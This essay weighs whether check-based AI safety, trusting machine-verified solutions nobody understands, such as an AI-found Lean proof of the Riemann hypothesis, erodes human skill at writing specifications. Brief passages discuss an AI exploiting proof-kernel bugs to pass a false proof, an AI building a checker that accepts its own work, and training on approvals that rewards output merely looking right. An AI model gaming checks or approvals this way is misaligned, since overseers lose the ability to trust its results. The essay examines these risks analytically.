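# Loss of the skill of writing specifications when machine solutions are never understood

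## Accepting answers by checking them

Several plans for using powerful AI safely would let people rely on answers that nobody understands. People write down exactly what requirements an acceptable answer must meet, an AI proposes an answer, and a trusted program checks whether it meets them. If it does, people use it, however long or strange it is. People must still choose a problem worth solving, state it precisely and notice when the statement is wrong. Mathematicians and engineers have mostly learned to do this by solving problems and studying how others solved them. If machines supply the solutions and nobody studies them, the skill might fade, or a new generation might never learn it. The checks would then keep working while the requirements got worse. How likely this is remains in dispute.

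A *specification* is a precise statement of what an acceptable answer must satisfy. A *solution* is anything a person or machine offers to meet it, such as a proof, program or design. A *checker* is a procedure, usually a program, that decides whether the solution meets the specification. Relying on a checker is attractive because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and the person checking doesn't need to know how the solver did it. An *opaque solution* is one that passes its check but that no person understands. *Check-based safety* means relying on checks of AI outputs without understanding the outputs.

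### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. Someone writes a specification requiring the output to be a list in which no number comes before a smaller one. An AI supplies a program and a proof that it meets this specification for every possible input, and a proof checker accepts the proof. The company runs the program on 3, 1, 2 and gets back an empty list. This meets the specification, which never required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

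The checker correctly accepted the empty list as sorted, because the list contains no number that comes before a smaller one. The specification writer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

The requirement that a sorted list contain "the same numbers" as the input is easy to get wrong. If it means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 passes despite dropping a duplicate. Each number must occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. A specification can also be too strict. If "increasing" means that each number must be strictly larger than the one before, no output for 3, 1, 3 can satisfy both requirements. That mistake wastes an afternoon, but the AI keeps failing, so somebody investigates. When a specification is too weak, the check succeeds, so there is no failure to investigate.

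Engineers call the checker's part *verification*, which means showing that a solution meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification describes what people wanted. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right versus building the right product. In the sorting case, the verification was flawless, but nobody had validated the specification. A program can help with validation, for instance by trying the specification on examples, but somebody still has to recognise that the empty list is not what the company meant.

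Real specifications can be nearly as short as the one for sorting. The creator of Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof), showed one in a talk in May 2026. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, from C into Lean, got the result to pass the test suite, and proved one theorem about it: for any data under a gigabyte, at any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but the theorem alone does not rule out a pair of programs that copy the data unchanged without compressing it. That isn't a concern here, because the AI was translating a real compressor.

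Until recently few people wrote software this way, because the proofs took too much work. The engineer Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of C. Langley expects language models to take over this work because, in principle, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is correct. In practice its form matters too, since engineers must realign proofs whenever the code changes and a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory, but neither problem gives anyone a reason to read the proof for its ideas.

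### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages.

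*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the proof's code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yet within a day the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of Lean code from an AI in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement or only a similar one, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement endorsed by the Lean FRO (the nonprofit behind Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative, the maintainers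 answered all four in the proof's favour.

Compiling the proof took powerful computers but little judgement. Dozens of people did it and got the same raw proof file. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, reported on the day of release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorem rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

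An AI could define something trivial in its own library, call it the zeta function, and prove a theorem about that. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement alone in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly that statement.

Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to accept or reject every proof, and people worried about bugs in it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledged after two postmortems in August that AI agents had become very effective at finding such bugs. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. Running several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, makes it unlikely that a single bug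 would lead them all to accept a false proof. A kernel written in Rust accepted the Riemann proof in about 28 minutes, and Breitner's own kernel, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three. There is also a proof that con-leche can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

Claude wrote con-leche and con-leche's proof under Breitner's close supervision, so Claude built one of the checkers that accepted its own proof. This is less circular than it sounds, because kernels with other origins agreed and the official Lean kernel had checked con-leche's proof. But somebody still had to read what con-leche's proof establishes and decide that it was the right thing to prove. Adding checkers shortens the list of things people must take on trust, but that list always includes a specification.

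Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. The new code proves the same theorems, word for word. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it.

### What people still had to judge

A proof checker's kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* gives the one-line Mathlib statement alongside a plain reading. The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another. In that reading, if zeta of *s* is 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

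Any clause of the formal statement could contain a mistake. The Riemann hypothesis excludes the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the formula describes them using *n* + 1 because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. Buzzard shows how easily this convention causes mistakes with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In it, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. This mistake makes the statement too strong, so no proof of it could compile.

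The reason for excluding 1 is subtler. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder. If the placeholder had happened to be 0, a statement without the exclusion would have been false because of a point that number theorists don't count as a zero.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, both research number theorists, wrote the statement. Loeffler has spent much of a career on L-functions, the family to which zeta belongs. In March 2023, colleagues on the Lean community's Zulip chat congratulated Loeffler on a proof, in about 800 lines, of the basic symmetry of the zeta function (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). A later change to mathlib proved that the Lean function agrees with the usual infinite series wherever the real part of *s* exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at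 1. By a theorem of complex analysis, only one function can have both properties, so anyone who knows the theorem can be sure that Lean's zeta is the right one without studying how Loeffler built it. The same change ends with the words "Just for fun, we also add a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis." When Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published their account of the project, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, the statement had been in the library for about two years, and other experts had gone over it.

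Validation went well here, but the conditions were nearly ideal, and worse ones are easy to find. To state the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, one group needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That is decent evidence for a classification, where a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but it would be worthless for the sorting program, where the wrong specification was the easy one to satisfy. Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean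 code in October, around 38 came with code that never states the paper's main claim.

None of this justifies going back to trusting proofs because people can read them. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

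The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on other grounds. They hold that a proof is something people can share and grasp, and that it gives each of them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They argue that the Lean code does not do this. Their view seems right about what mathematicians value, but it does not bear on whether the theorem is true. Understanding may also come later. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, still a draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. A great many mathematicians want to understand this proof, but few will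 want to understand the ten-thousandth machine-made proof or a scheduling program for a port.

### Safety by specification

Some researchers want to extend the method from theorems to the behaviour of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest version, a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) also proposes building advanced AI that provably meets human-specified requirements, with AI doing most of the proving. The appeal is that people can trust a proof that has passed a sound checker without trusting the AI or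 following its reasoning.

Writing these specifications is much harder than what Loeffler and Stoll had to do. For an AI that runs part of a power grid, someone has to decide which effects on the grid, and on the people who depend on it, are acceptable, and no theorem singles out one correct answer as complex analysis does for the zeta function. Someone also has to judge the world model. If it omits a route by which a fault can spread, the proof still goes through, but the guarantee is no better than the one on the empty list. The specification would also be new, and perhaps only a handful of people would ever read it. AI can draft specifications, but someone then has to judge the draft, and both people and machines make errors at this often enough to measure.

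Under any of these plans, people still choose the problem, state it, and validate the statement. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but mathematicians still have to judge whether a result is interesting. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had finished all three jobs before Claude started. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, Loeffler and Stoll put it into Lean, and number theorists vetted their statement. All of them had learned the subject from proofs that people could read.

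Could people who never understood the solutions to earlier problems still choose the next problem, state it, and notice when the specification is missing a clause?

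## The case that specification expertise will fade

Several people who have thought about this expect the answer to be no, at least in the long run. Call the skill of choosing, stating and checking problems *specification expertise*. Those who expect it to fade include a psychologist who studied plant operators, several mathematicians and some AI safety researchers. None of them makes the whole argument alone. Assembled from their work and put as strongly as possible, it runs:

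1. People build specification expertise by working through solutions, their own and other people's.
2. If solutions are opaque, people stop doing that work.
3. A skill that people stop using fades, and a skill that they never practise never forms.
4. Nobody notices the loss, because the checks keep passing.
5. Check-based safety needs the skill most when a specification is wrong, which is exactly when the checks don't help.

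If all five hold, check-based safety slowly destroys a skill it depends on, and the first warning may be damage from a bad specification. Even a small decline in the skill could matter. People might get only slightly worse at spotting missing clauses while machines take on much larger jobs, and each missed clause would then do more harm.

The claim about wrong specifications follows from what a checker does, and engineers also meet the problem in practice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote along with machine-checked proofs. The proofs ruled out whole classes of defect, but a faulty encoder for the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM passed because the specification did not match the published standard. The engineers rate such mismatches as the largest remaining risk.

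The claim that people stop working through opaque solutions is partly empirical. By definition, nobody understands an opaque solution, but people could study it until they did, or practise on older problems with readable solutions. It is unclear whether they would. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls announcing a favourite theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, with no written proof, hoping that some younger mathematician would work it out properly. He now thinks the announcement removed the incentive to do so. If a human's claim on a result can put people off, a machine's finished proof might too. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof shows that people will still labour over a theorem that famous, so the doubt is about less famous theorems.

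The argument's other premises are empirical: that solving problems teaches people to specify them, that the skill fades or never forms without practice, and that only the checks would reveal the loss. Even the most discussed field evidence of AI-related skill loss, from colonoscopy, remains in dispute, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that people will continue to validate specifications. If machines come to do that better, the skill could fade without making anyone less safe.

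### Bainbridge's plant operators

The worry dates back at least to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examined industrial plants where machines ran a process and people supervised. Designers automated because they thought operators unreliable, but left them the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice that meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Writing specifications is partly a leftover task of this kind. People do it because only they know what they want, but also because machines have taken over most of the other work.

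Bainbridge argues that operators need a good knowledge of the process to deal with unusual situations. Operators who only watch lose that knowledge because people retrieve most easily what they use often. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. New operators have a worse problem, because this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". People who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises understand little of it and remember less.

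The unusual situation for a specification writer is a new problem. Someone who has only taken a course on specifications will know that a sorted list must contain the same numbers as the input, because the course covered sorting. They won't have learned from it which clause is missing from the specification for a port's schedule.

Bainbridge also saw why early results would look good. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had mostly run those plants by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. Similarly, the people who wrote and vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis all trained on readable proofs, so its success is weak evidence about the specifications people will write in 2060. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed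 53 of them, a senior engineer made the same point about their own work. They mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they credited to having learned software engineering "the hard way". They thought someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep growing.

Bainbridge's best-known point is that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". The computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge at some "meta-level" whether the decisions look acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so the person has no adequate basis for judging them.

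Check-based safety has a decent answer to half of this problem, since a proof checker can check every step. The other half, validation, remains possible as long as the machine is better than people only at finding answers. A person who is bad at sudoku can still know exactly what a finished grid should look like. Validation becomes difficult when the requirement itself goes beyond what people know. If an AI builds the mathematical model of a power grid because people cannot build one as good, the people who must decide whether the model leaves anything out are in the position of Bainbridge's monitor.

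The analogy with Bainbridge's operators is weak in other places too. Her operators work under time pressure. Some came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and an operator who has to act quickly must do without that. A specification writer can take a month, consult colleagues and try the specification on examples. Bainbridge concedes that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Specification writers also don't have to take over from the machine. An operator who takes over when out of practice can set the whole process oscillating, but if an AI fails to find a proof, the only result is that we have no proof. Losing the ability to solve problems is therefore dangerous only if people also lose the ability to state them.

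It is even harder to see how the skill of writing specifications could fade from disuse. Operators of a good automated plant have nothing to do, but specification writers would have plenty of work, because more problems are worth stating when solutions are easy to get.

The case for fading has to rest on feedback, which Bainbridge said knowledge also needs. A specification that is too weak, like the one for sorting, produces no failed check to learn from. Someone could write weak specifications for twenty years and feel very experienced without having learned to write better ones. The lack of time pressure helps specification writers, but it can also hide a loss of skill. An emergency at a plant exposes a rusty operator within minutes, and a specification writer may never face one.

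### What solving teaches

People used to get some feedback on their specifications from solving problems and reading solutions. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program can satisfy it by returning an empty list. A programmer writing the sort by hand would not do that, and anyone who read a program that did would see that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A mathematician working through a proof may notice that it never uses one of the theorem's hypotheses, or that a supposedly deep theorem follows in two lines. Either is a good reason to check the statement again.

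Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that procedures and designs describe work as somebody imagined it, which always differs from the work people do. Systems run mostly because people on the spot compensate for the difference. Human solvers do this for loose specifications, but a pass-or-fail check does not push a machine to do the same.

For most of the history of mathematics, as De Toffoli and Duede point out, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, and those ideas then kept the subject going. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, lists goals that used to advance together, such as solving problems, developing techniques and training students, so mathematicians could pursue one and expect the rest to follow. Tao thinks heavy optimisation for solved problems could separate these goals. If Tao is right that they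 used to advance together, nobody has had to find out which of them the skill of posing problems depends on.

The mathematician Thomas Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, argues that mathematical judgement depends on technical competence. Mathematicians judge which questions deserve attention, whether a generalisation is natural or artificial, whether an obstacle is conceptual or merely technical, and when to trust a suggestion from a person or a machine. In Koberda's view, nobody can do this in a field "without possessing enough of that field internally" to recognise its structures and difficulties. Being good at managing people or machines is no substitute for this judgement, which people develop through something like an apprenticeship, with worked examples, failed attempts and the company of others who know more.

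Koberda does not ask for virtuosity, or for the ability to carry out every hard argument unaided, and grants that some of the tedium in mathematical training is wasted time. What matters is which tasks people hand over. *Productive offloading* removes drudgery and leaves intact the competence behind a person's judgement, while *premature offloading* hands a machine a task that would have formed that competence. A mathematician with thirty years' experience can therefore safely delegate things that a student cannot.

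Koberda's most striking example is a subtly wrong argument that anyone can elicit from an AI but that may take years of training to diagnose. This isn't much of a problem for check-based safety, because a proof checker would reject the argument in seconds. But the same problem arises with specifications. An AI can draft a plausible definition almost instantly, and noticing that it defines the wrong thing takes someone who knows the subject. The thousands of lines of AI-generated definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem are already a case of this.

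This is an experienced mathematician's account of how the skill forms, and no experiment supports it. Koberda says it is not yet clear whether AI offers a shortcut to the same judgement, and that working out which offloading is premature will probably take many years of evidence. Koberda accepts that machines may eventually do all of this better than people, but still wants people to keep doing it, arguing that a society that cannot question the systems it depends on has given up part of its self-government. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to preserve the skill even if losing it would cause no accidents.

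Tao gives a reason to doubt that an AI could make up for the lost work by explaining its solutions clearly. Human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn from these where to slow down. Tao recalls that he came to understand how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers. An AI's polish can remove those traces, leaving a readable text that is hard to learn from. If Tao is right, even a readable solution may teach less than the struggle it replaced, though this alone doesn't show that the missing lesson is how to write specifications.

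### When people only approve

Many specification writers may soon write little. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which draws on a roundtable, predicts that AI agents will infer formal specifications from documents, code and bug reports, while developers assess whether these specifications capture what users want. The roundtable's participants did not think that engineers would need to become experts in formal methods. A developer in that job would again be a monitor, which would make the comparison with Bainbridge's operators much closer.

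In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize the effect of supervising AI agents as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading what they approve. Users also seek less evidence and consider fewer alternatives, and people new to a task may never learn it well enough to catch a mistake. Experienced developers adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, which repeats the sorting mistake because tests are also a specification.

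Much of this concerns fatigue and attention while an agent is working, and it applies only weakly to someone who can read a draft specification over a quiet week. Their point about training applies much better. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. Tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, and training on those approvals leads later systems to produce more output that people approve without scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it. If a model that drafts specifications were rewarded whenever people accepted a draft, training would favour specifications that look right. No checker protects against that, and human skill would be fading just as the drafts became harder to fault.

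They also answer objections, but their answers apply to specifications with mixed success. To the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authorisation for a plan already in motion. That is a fair reply about agents, but a draft specification is much more like the document. Their reply to the hope that better explanations will solve the problem applies more easily to specifications. They argue that explanations work only on people who can still weigh them, which is the ability in question.

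### The client who cannot tell

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that people cannot successfully outsource thinking in a field they do not understand. Wentworth's example is a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert's competence does not help, because the request is impossible. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people outsource thinking they could not do themselves, especially if they ask AI systems to work out how to make AI safe.

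A more expert AI does not remove the obstacle, because the client still does not know what to ask for. Even telling a real expert from a confident fraud takes some expertise. Clients who cannot see that the work has failed cannot learn by trial and error, and people who write weak specifications are in the same position.

Check-based safety would protect the client in the sketch, because no flat drawing contains seven mutually perpendicular lines and so none would pass the check. Another of Wentworth's examples is more troubling. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Colleagues inspect the model's internals and correctly report that it is not trying to deceive anyone, only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy, but the inspection didn't test whether people would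 be happy with the results.

Critics replied that people constantly outsource work they could not do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Wentworth answered that outsourcing mostly succeeds when the buyer could have done each piece, or when the product is standard and other experts keep its makers honest. The Moon landing still seems to be a counterexample, since anyone with a television could check it. Some specifications are that easy to check, but the dispute is over whether the ones that matter for safety are. "No unacceptable effects on the power grid" does not seem to be that easy.

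Wentworth advises the client to learn the field, and thinks that partial knowledge usually gives partial protection. By the same logic, a client who loses some knowledge loses some protection. Wentworth's client never knew the subject, but according to the five-step argument, today's experts or their successors will end up in the same position.

### How the loss could stay hidden

Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault, because the controller compensates for each change until the trend is beyond control. A capable and well-meaning AI could hide gaps in specifications in the same way. The zlib theorem didn't require any compression, but the converted program compressed anyway. Each time a solution does something its specification should have required but didn't, the author gets evidence that the specification was fine. The author may discover the gap only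 when some later system uses it. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) calls the incomplete and inconsistent specifications that pile up in a project "specification debt".

By contrast, *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, treats *deskilling*, the loss of a skill, as the most visible of the harms it considers, because scores drop on assessments that the same learner used to pass. Both views can be right, because deskilling shows up where somebody tests for it, and medical training involves many tests. People who write specifications are rarely tested on spotting bad ones, so whether the loss stays hidden depends partly on whether anyone checks.

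How serious the loss is also depends on who loses the skill. A single mathematician or engineer who gets rusty can compare their ability with what it used to be, and can recover fairly simply by going back to doing the work. One of the Anthropic engineers admitted to losing software skills but was relaxed about it, since they "could come back if they ever needed to". That may well be true for one person.

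A new generation has no earlier scores to fall from, so the problem for them is *skill formation*, acquiring the skill at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are also the tasks they are most likely to hand to AI first. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which is about how companies develop products, describes a possible result, an organisation full of sophisticated users of AI output who cannot recognise when it is wrong. Nobody there would notice the problem until a truly new problem required judgement that none of them had developed.

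The supply of newcomers could also dry up. Koberda reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional research project might prepare them for a career that will no longer exist in recognisable form. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) includes this warning: "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years."

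A community can lose knowledge that no single member holds. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), the postdoctoral mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan describes how an area's papers can stay available after the people who could read, question and teach them are gone. He expects such a community to be much harder to rebuild than to keep. Some of its knowledge was never in the papers. Koberda mentions approaches that quietly failed, and which conjectures the experts really believe. People pass on that sort of knowledge in conversation, and several of Anthropic's staff said they now take to Claude the questions they once took to colleagues. One missed having junior engineers come by, but admitted that the junior engineers got better answers and learned faster.

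For specifications, the loss of people who can read a statement critically may be the worst of these losses. If Loeffler or Stoll had been rusty and made a slip, one of the experts who went over their statement would probably have caught it. Once no such readers are left, slips will go uncorrected.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) thinks it plausible that human understanding of mathematics will stall by default because of how universities and journals work, even if AI systems become far better at mathematics than any person. But Litt expects mathematicians to change those institutions in time.

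## The cases that it will last, or will not be missed

Litt expects mathematicians to cope, but others doubt there is much of a problem. Some think stating a problem never depended on understanding solutions, and some expect people to understand the machines' solutions eventually. Others compare the skill to long division, or expect machines to write better specifications than people do. The five-step argument needs all its steps, so it fails if the critics are right about any one of them.

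### Stating a problem without solving it

Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859 without a proof, and nobody found one for the next 167 years. When Claude proved it, Riemann's statement needed no correction. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls hearing about Fermat's Last Theorem when he was around 11 and making a fairly serious attempt to prove it. Although he had no chance of succeeding, he understood what he was trying to prove.

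*Separability*, as we might call it, is the view that people can say precisely what they want without knowing how anyone would achieve it. The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) comes close to this view in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He expects people to keep deciding which questions matter and developing the concepts that make the answers illuminating, even if they hand all theorem proving to machines. He points out that physicists and engineers already use mathematical theories all the time and rarely bother with proofs.

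Programmers, too, rely on machine output that hardly anyone reads. A *compiler* is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and programmers don't seem to have become worse at saying what they want since they stopped reading those instructions. The comparison with mathematics is closer than it may look, because there is a precise correspondence between proofs and programs. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes this correspondence will let mathematicians use what researchers have learned about how people understand software.

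History also offers some encouragement. The Stanford PhD student Stepan Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that John von Neumann, while designing the early computer ENIAC, assumed programmers would be low-skilled workers because turning instructions into machine code was purely mechanical. Machines did take over that translation, but by the end of the century software companies still employed many highly skilled people. Nesterov also points to programs that nobody understands at any level. A neural network can tell cats from dogs, and although no human can explain how by looking at its matrices, anyone can check whether its answer is right.

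But a programmer gives the compiler a solution written out step by step, which the compiler only has to preserve, whereas the specification for sorting left the method open. Someone who has never read machine code still spends all day working through solutions, running them and discovering that they are wrong. Compilers therefore show that people can stop understanding one layer of a system while they work hard in the layer above. Under check-based safety, the layer above contains only specifications, and the AI supplies the solutions.

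Compilers also cause trouble where the language leaves something undefined. In 2009 a driver in the Linux kernel turned out to have a security hole that its source code seemed to rule out. The code used a pointer and then, on the next line, checked that the pointer wasn't null. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program uses a null pointer, so the compiler was allowed to treat the check as pointless, and it removed it. This left a hole that existed only in the compiled output, which programmers don't read.

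Riemann had no proof of his hypothesis, but he understood a great deal of mathematics that other people had proved. His example shows that people can pose a good problem without having its solution, which nobody disputes, but not that they can do so without understanding the solutions to earlier problems.

Gowers's story is more useful here, because he explains what the failed attempt taught him. He started by looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He worked out that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. When he was later taught difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

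So he learned without a solution to read, and he would have lost nothing if the proof had been opaque. But he learned by trying to solve the problem, and people may stop trying once a machine has the answer. It may have helped that he didn't know Euler had settled the case of cubes more than two centuries earlier.

Physicists and engineers are mixed evidence too. Klainerman's full remark is that they rarely concern themselves with the precise *statements* of theorems, much less the proofs. So people who work without proofs apparently also work without the precision that a checker requires.

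On the separability view, people do not learn to write specifications by working through solutions. It would count against this view if, of two groups of specification writers with the same hours of training, the group that had never worked through solutions overlooked more of the missing clauses. Famous problems that people posed before anyone solved them do not settle the question.

### Understanding that arrives later

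On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours, that it runs to 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and that no one had yet publicly said they had read it in full. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration that called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for insight and warned that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could destroy fertile ground. More than 7,000 people signed it within about a week.

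People in the argument that followed disagreed about when understanding has to come and who has to supply it, but hardly any of them opposed understanding itself.

Gowers had already made the optimistic case with a thought experiment in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He imagines that AI reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds there. Software formalises the solutions, so nobody doubts them, and a language model explains each one in as much detail as the reader wants. He asks whether people should resist that future, and if so, why. He would be sad to lose the satisfaction of struggling with a problem for years, but he can't see that as a reason to stop everyone else from having the answers.

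Machines that can prove theorems may also be able to explain them. When someone names a job that only people will do, Gowers asks, "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" He applies the question to his own best suggestion, that mathematicians might pick out the good parts of machine-made mathematics and write books about them. A future chatbot might talk briefly with a reader about their tastes and background, then write the ideal textbook for that person. Language models are often pretty good at explaining proofs already.

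Mathematicians have also found solutions before understanding them in the past. Klainerman's example is Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then found the reason, which lies in the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory changed all of algebra. Klainerman would happily treat a machine's proof the same way, as raw material to digest and build on.

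Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, gives an example that unfolded more slowly. Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry was published in 1868, and Felix Klein, then a young mathematician, found much of it obscure and difficult. Klein later remarked that modern readers, who grow up with these ideas, only admire how clear it is.

Several people have proposed ways to make this happen deliberately. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026) wants many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one extraordinary set of machine-made ideas with help from AI systems. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, would give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had (*If math is more than proof*, 2026). Gowers would give most of the credit to the person who digests a proof rather than to whoever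 typed the prompt. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford says we should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, not a stock of unsolved problems.

Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "tremendous ideas" in the more than 700 papers OpenAI released in October, but also found the papers atrociously written. Bad writing can be fixed, but Gamburd expects something worse, proofs so sprawling that nobody could understand them in a lifetime, because training on a proof checker's verdict rewards a correct proof whether or not anyone can read it. Mathematicians have always relied on results they haven't checked, but Gamburd compares that to holding a promissory note that anyone with the training could redeem, which isn't possible with an unreadable proof. Gamburd describes the training incentive fairly, but developers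 could change it by also rewarding proofs that people manage to follow, though they don't have to.

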